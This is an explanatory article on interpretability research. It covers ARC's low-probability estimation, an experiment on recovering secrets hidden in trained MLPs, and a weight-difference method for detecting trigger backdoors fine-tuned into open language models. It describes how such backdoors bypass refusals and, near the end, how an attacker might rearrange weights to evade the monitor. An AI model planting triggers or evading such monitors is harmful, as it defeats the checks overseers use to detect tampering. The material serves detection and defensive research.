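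Realistic inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC accepts that researchers must learn about these inputs from samples. It is stricter about how they study the model, because training may have selected weights that only appear safe, whereas nobody has optimised the world's data to mislead researchers.

The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, tied to practical value. But the evidence comes mainly from problems with random components, such as wide random networks. By late 2025 ARC had made progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the output weights, but it hadn't fully solved even that case. ARC also has no competitive estimate for AlgZoo's 432-weight network. The conjecture extends far beyond these examples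 and, if it is true, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

### Secrets that deeper networks hide

Another experiment shows how hard it can be to find rare behaviour in a trained network. The researchers trained MLPs to recognise 16 secret bit strings and reject all others, then tried to recover the secrets from the finished networks. In the main comparison there were $2^{28}$ possible inputs, so a random input had about a 1 in 17 million chance of being a secret. The researchers could still run the networks on every input, which confirmed that they had memorised the strings.

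The networks were trained in two ways. In balanced training, half of the examples were secrets and half were random strings. In the harder version, half were random strings and the rest were copies of secrets in which each bit had a small chance of being flipped. The network therefore had to reject many strings that closely resembled secrets.

The researchers searched for the secrets by changing one or two bits at a time to raise the network's output, and by following gradients. For some networks, they also read candidate strings directly from the weights and used them as starting points. Each method could use about 2% of the computation needed to try every input. The table shows how many secrets the best method recovered, as a range across four types of network.

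| Hidden layers | Balanced training | Training with near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.75 to 16 | 12.75 to 16 |
| Two | 13.75 to 16 | 0.25 to 4.25 |
| Three | 9.5 to 14.5 | 0.25 to 2 |

Random guessing with the same budget would find about 0.3 secrets, so for some of the deeper networks the searches were no better than guessing. The likely reason is that these networks had learned to reject near-misses. After balanced training, a string that resembles a secret may also score fairly highly, so a search can change one bit at a time and follow the rising score to the secret. Learning to reject near-misses may remove that rise in score. Wu and Hilton's random walk also relies on gradients and single-token changes, so it could have trouble for the same reason.

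The researchers also trained a transformer on thousands of example networks to read a network's weights and output its secrets. For networks with three hidden layers and 64-bit secrets, its 16 best guesses contained 1.8 of the 16 secrets on average, and its 1,024 best guesses contained 3.3. Searches that started from strings in the first layer's weights found 1.7, while the other searches found essentially none. For 34-bit secrets, the transformer did slightly worse than the searches that started from the weights, and both found fewer than 0.1.

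Nobody had deliberately obfuscated these networks, so ordinary training can produce rare behaviour that current methods can't locate. However, the secrets were random strings, which can't be described more briefly than by listing them. Doubled letters and long carries were easier to find because a simple mechanism affected a whole class of inputs. It may still be possible to estimate how often the network accepts an input without recovering the strings. The researchers suggest using the training data as well as the weights, and asking which other inputs a network will treat like the ones it has memorised.

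### Comparing a model with an earlier version

The problem is easier when the behaviour comes from fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and the weights from before it are available. For example, someone might fine-tune a backdoor into an open model, so that it refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for such changes by subtracting the old weights from the new ones.

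For each weight matrix they study, they split the difference $\Delta W$ into simple parts with a singular value decomposition:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each part responds to one input pattern, $v_i$, and writes in one output direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If fine-tuning mainly taught the model to react to a trigger, the strongest parts should reflect this. Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from one attention matrix and one MLP matrix in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

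One way to detect a trigger without any examples of it is to run the model on ordinary conversations and record how closely its internal activity aligns with each of a set of directions. The monitor then flags a new input if the alignment with any direction falls outside the range seen so far.

In nine of the 13 backdoored models tested, the method flagged every response to a harmful prompt containing the trigger. It flagged 99% in another model and 75%, 67% and 44% in the remaining three. It wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of ordinary conversations. The model with the 67% rate had trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in normal conversations and so widen the range the method treats as normal. Removing the model's activity along the flagged directions completely stopped the attack in nine models.

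On five of these models, Zhong and Raghunathan also measured how much the internal activity of the old and new models differed on each prompt. With false alarms limited to 2%, this caught 12% to 97% of the triggered prompts, while the weight-based method caught at least 98.7% in every model.

They also tested three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge or harmful abilities. The method flagged 91% of one model's responses about Harry Potter, 36% of another's responses about hazardous biology and 95% of the third's responses to harmful requests. It wrongly flagged at most 1.8% of ordinary conversations.

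This method can recognise a trigger when someone uses it, but it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. To describe what fine-tuning has added, researchers need a large collection of inputs that happens to include the relevant kind. Zhong and Raghunathan ran three popular open models on a million conversations and read the conversations with the most extreme alignments. For OLMo, many were requests to write prompts for image generators. They traced these requests to a dataset used in OLMo's fine-tuning. A search like this can identify a common topic, but it would probably miss a secret password because ordinary conversations are unlikely to contain it.

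An attacker who knows about the method could rearrange the model's internal dimensions so that subtracting the old weights no longer gives a meaningful difference. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the difference would then be suspiciously large. When they applied the decomposition to the new weights without subtracting the old ones, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.
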